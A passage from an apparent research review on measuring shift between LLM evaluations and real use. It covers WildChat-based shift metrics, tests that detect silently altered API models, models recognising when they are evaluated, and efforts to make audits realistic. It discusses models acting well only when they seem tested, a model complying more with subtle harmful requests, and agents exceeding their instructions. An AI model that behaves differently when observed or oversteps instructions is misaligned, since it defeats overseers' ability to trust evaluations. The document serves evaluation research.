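Seegmiller and Preum applied MAUVE to WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They call their framework LENS. It uses the first prompt and response from about 479,000 conversations classified as English, held between April 2023 and May 2024, and splits them in three ways:

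- by time, into 12 equal blocks that they call months
- by user group, according to when people first used the service and how often
- by region, with nine places including California, Paris and Tokyo

Pairing these groups gave 192 settings, each with one set of prompts for fine-tuning a model and another to represent deployment. The shift in each setting was measured using 1,000 prompts from each set.

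To find out whether the shift mattered, they fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, giving 81 models. Each model answered 100 deployment prompts per setting. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were better than those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the deployment group. The table averages the results over the three base models.

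| Split | Settings | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss, meaning that a model lost 73% of comparisons, on average, to one trained on the shifted data. This is not a 73% drop in accuracy, because a good answer can still lose a comparison. Two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose 42% of comparisons, so the 44% loss for the time split is close to what we would see with no effect.

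MAUVE only partly predicted the losses. Across the time settings, the shift and the loss rate both grew as the gap between training and deployment widened. Seegmiller and Preum call this a correlation but give no coefficient. MAUVE did not predict the differences between splits. The user-group split had slightly less measured shift than the time split but about twice the loss rate. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for the time split, but lost 77% of comparisons.

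The design may explain some of this. In the time split, the oracle's training pool contains all the months available to its opponent, plus later ones, so the two models learn from much the same data, whereas in the other splits their training data share no groups. Some heavy users also sent many variations of one template, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. A loss rate for two models trained on random samples would help separate these effects from the shift itself.

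BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, matched MAUVE in ranking regions as the most shifted and user groups as the least. But perplexity put user groups slightly below the random baseline, as if they had not shifted at all. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the base models had been pretrained on so much text that they assigned few prompts a low probability.

They also read 90 pairs of prompts to find out what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, which suggests people had learned how to use the model. Some regional differences were linguistic, and one example from Paris was in French despite the filter for English. A company that found a MAUVE of 0.05 would want to rule out a filtering failure like that before concluding that its customers want different things.

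### Detecting a changed model

The outputs in a log can shift because the inputs changed or because the provider changed the model, and the two causes are hard to separate in the log. Sending the same fixed prompts each time removes any shift in the inputs, so any remaining shift in the outputs comes from the model or the system that runs it.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this principle to models that companies serve through an API. Its test uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare completions from the API with completions from a reference, such as the published weights or the same API a month earlier. The kernel counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token, and it is 0 for completions of different prompts.

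In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts to have the model continue passages from Wikipedia. They sampled an average of 10 completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which leaves a detectable pattern in the text. Power was much lower when the only change was to 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

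They then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model from one provider) serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave completions that differed from those of Meta's published weights, including all of Perplexity's endpoints. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the published weights as that model is from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each audit cost less than $1.

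A difference in distribution did not always mean worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distance explained only 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so an alarm may not mean that anyone has replaced the model. It also found power below 20%, and usually close to 5%, for detecting quantization of smaller models, so the median power of 77.4% is a poor guide to any particular model and change.

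Later methods need fewer or cheaper queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one API response per prompt and ranks it among several responses from a reference copy. If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely. The auditor does most of the sampling on their own hardware, but needs a copy of the model.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an API the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary between identical requests because servers process requests in varying batches, so the researchers compare averages with a permutation test. To measure the method's sensitivity, they made 290 slightly altered versions of five models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The costs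 below are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed what had changed. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

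Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by searching for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two tokens tie, tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one it outputs, so the answer varies. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the answer stops varying. Three samples from an even tie agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. Agreement on all of five independent prompts would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

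With five prompts and three samples per prompt, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The cheapest comparable result for Model Equality Testing was 0.88 at $67. Suitable prompts existed for up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model had begun to go to a different one.

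A monitor this sensitive will detect changes that don't matter for an evaluation, such as a single step of fine-tuning. The company could use it as a cheap first check and rerun part of its evaluation when it detects a change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) instead tests the behaviour of interest directly. It scores each answer, for example for toxicity, and bets on whether the scores of the old and new models differ by more than a chosen tolerance. As with other betting tests, the auditor may check the result after every answer.

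*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses permutation tests on the distances between outputs and accumulates evidence over time. It found large differences in stability between providers of nominally the same model, so an evaluation run through one provider may not describe the model a company buys from another.

### When the model can recognise the test

A language model that can tell an evaluation from real use is itself a critic. As with any classifier, its accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation between the two sets of transcripts. Most studies report AUROC instead. At any cutoff on the model's scores, the share of evaluation transcripts above it exceeds the share of deployment transcripts by at most the total variation. Adding this up over all cutoffs gives

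AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − total variation)²/2

and therefore

total variation ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement, in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to classify each one as evaluation or deployment. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with tools. If those figures are exact, the total variation distance between evaluation and deployment transcripts is at least 0.42 overall and 0.68 for agents.

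Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, updated the experiment with 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from deployment. Each of 12 models answered up to five yes/no questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could be almost useless for another. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, which implies a total variation of at least 0.31 for the lowest AUROC and at least 0.53 for the highest. These figures may be slightly high because they include the 20% of transcripts used to choose the questions.

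The bounds describe these collections, and some of the difference between the collections has little to do with testing. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts and 56% of the deployment transcripts, so format alone accounts for a total variation of 0.20. Scores also depended on which model wrote the answers, which explained 11.25% of the variation when six models judged one another's deployment transcripts. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Regenerating the last few messages with another model did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

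A model's internal activations may also encode the difference when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted linear critics to the activations of several models, using 200 WildChat prompts and 200 evaluation prompts. On new prompts from WildChat and MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the AUROC at the best layer exceeded 0.7 for every model, which implies a total variation of at least 0.22. The critics may have learned only to recognize MASK prompts. The bound would still hold, but the result is weak evidence that the models have a general representation of being tested.

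### Making evaluations more like real use

Automated audits are especially easy to recognise because one model invents the whole situation. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of the target model's actions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues showed target models an audit and a real transcript side by side and asked which was more realistic (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). If the two are indistinguishable, the target should choose the audit half the time. The bound above also applies to these pairwise choices, with the target's accuracy in place of AUROC.

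In their main remedy, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the target model criticises the drafts and picks the one most like real use. The bounds in the table are calculated as if the measured win rates were exact.

| Target model | Audit wins, before | Total variation at least | Audit wins, after | Total variation at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 0.55 | 26% | 0.28 |
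| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0.80 | 7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.86 | 6% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.32 |

The lower bounds fell, but the true total variation may have fallen by less. The remedy selects messages that fool the target model, which also judges the result, so a different critic might still separate the transcripts easily. The real transcripts also came from only 20 WildChat conversations and 20 coding sessions by research fellows. For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also placed the target inside the software that real coding agents use. This alone raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

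Making the audits more realistic also raised scores for concerning behaviour for three of the models and lowered them for GPT-5.5. The refined audits replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones hidden in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 complied with the subtler requests more often.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real, public coding sessions partway through and let an auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges. A judge compared the results with 30 other real sessions. The continued sessions won 42% of comparisons, the original sessions won 43%, and audits built from scratch won 29%. The 43% is a useful baseline because even real sessions may not win half the time against a small reference set.

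The gap of one percentage point was estimated from only ten source sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points below the originals to 1.5 points above. The judge also read whole transcripts, and the genuine text at the start probably diluted any artificial signs in the last few exchanges. The target models never stated that they were in a test in the 900 audits, though they expressed uncertainty about it in five of them.

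A model's ability to recognise evaluations matters more than an ordinary shift of the same size if the model acts on it. If a model behaves well on every input that looks like a test and misbehaves on some that do not, its failures are concentrated where the likelihood ratio is high, which is close to the worst case for the limits on the failure rate. Reweighting would then rely on the few evaluation transcripts that look like real use, if there are any. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise evaluations when asked, so a high AUROC does not show that a model behaves this way.

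### What outsiders cannot test

An outsider can detect a change in a model by sending the same prompts repeatedly to its public API. But comparing an evaluation with actual use requires users' conversations, which providers keep private. Lim and Neo point out that Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their own traffic and found agents exceeding their instructions, and that independent researchers cannot repeat the analysis. For many models with public weights, nobody does such monitoring.

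Public collections are an imperfect substitute. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations, and the version in LENS ends in May 2024. The sessions that Lim and Neo used came from public code repositories. People with confidential work are probably rare in both. A test against these collections measures the distance between evaluation data and volunteers' data, which could be larger or smaller than the distance between evaluation data and data from a provider's paying customers.

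A provider could run the comparison internally and publish only the held-out accuracy of a critic, with the sample sizes and a description of how it drew the transcripts. It could also publish the number of conversations in each of a fixed set of clusters, which is all MAUVE needs after the embedding step. Very small clusters might identify individual customers, so the provider would have to merge them, which would hide the rare new uses that an evaluation is most likely to have missed. Outsiders would also have to trust the counts unless an auditor with access to the conversations checked them.
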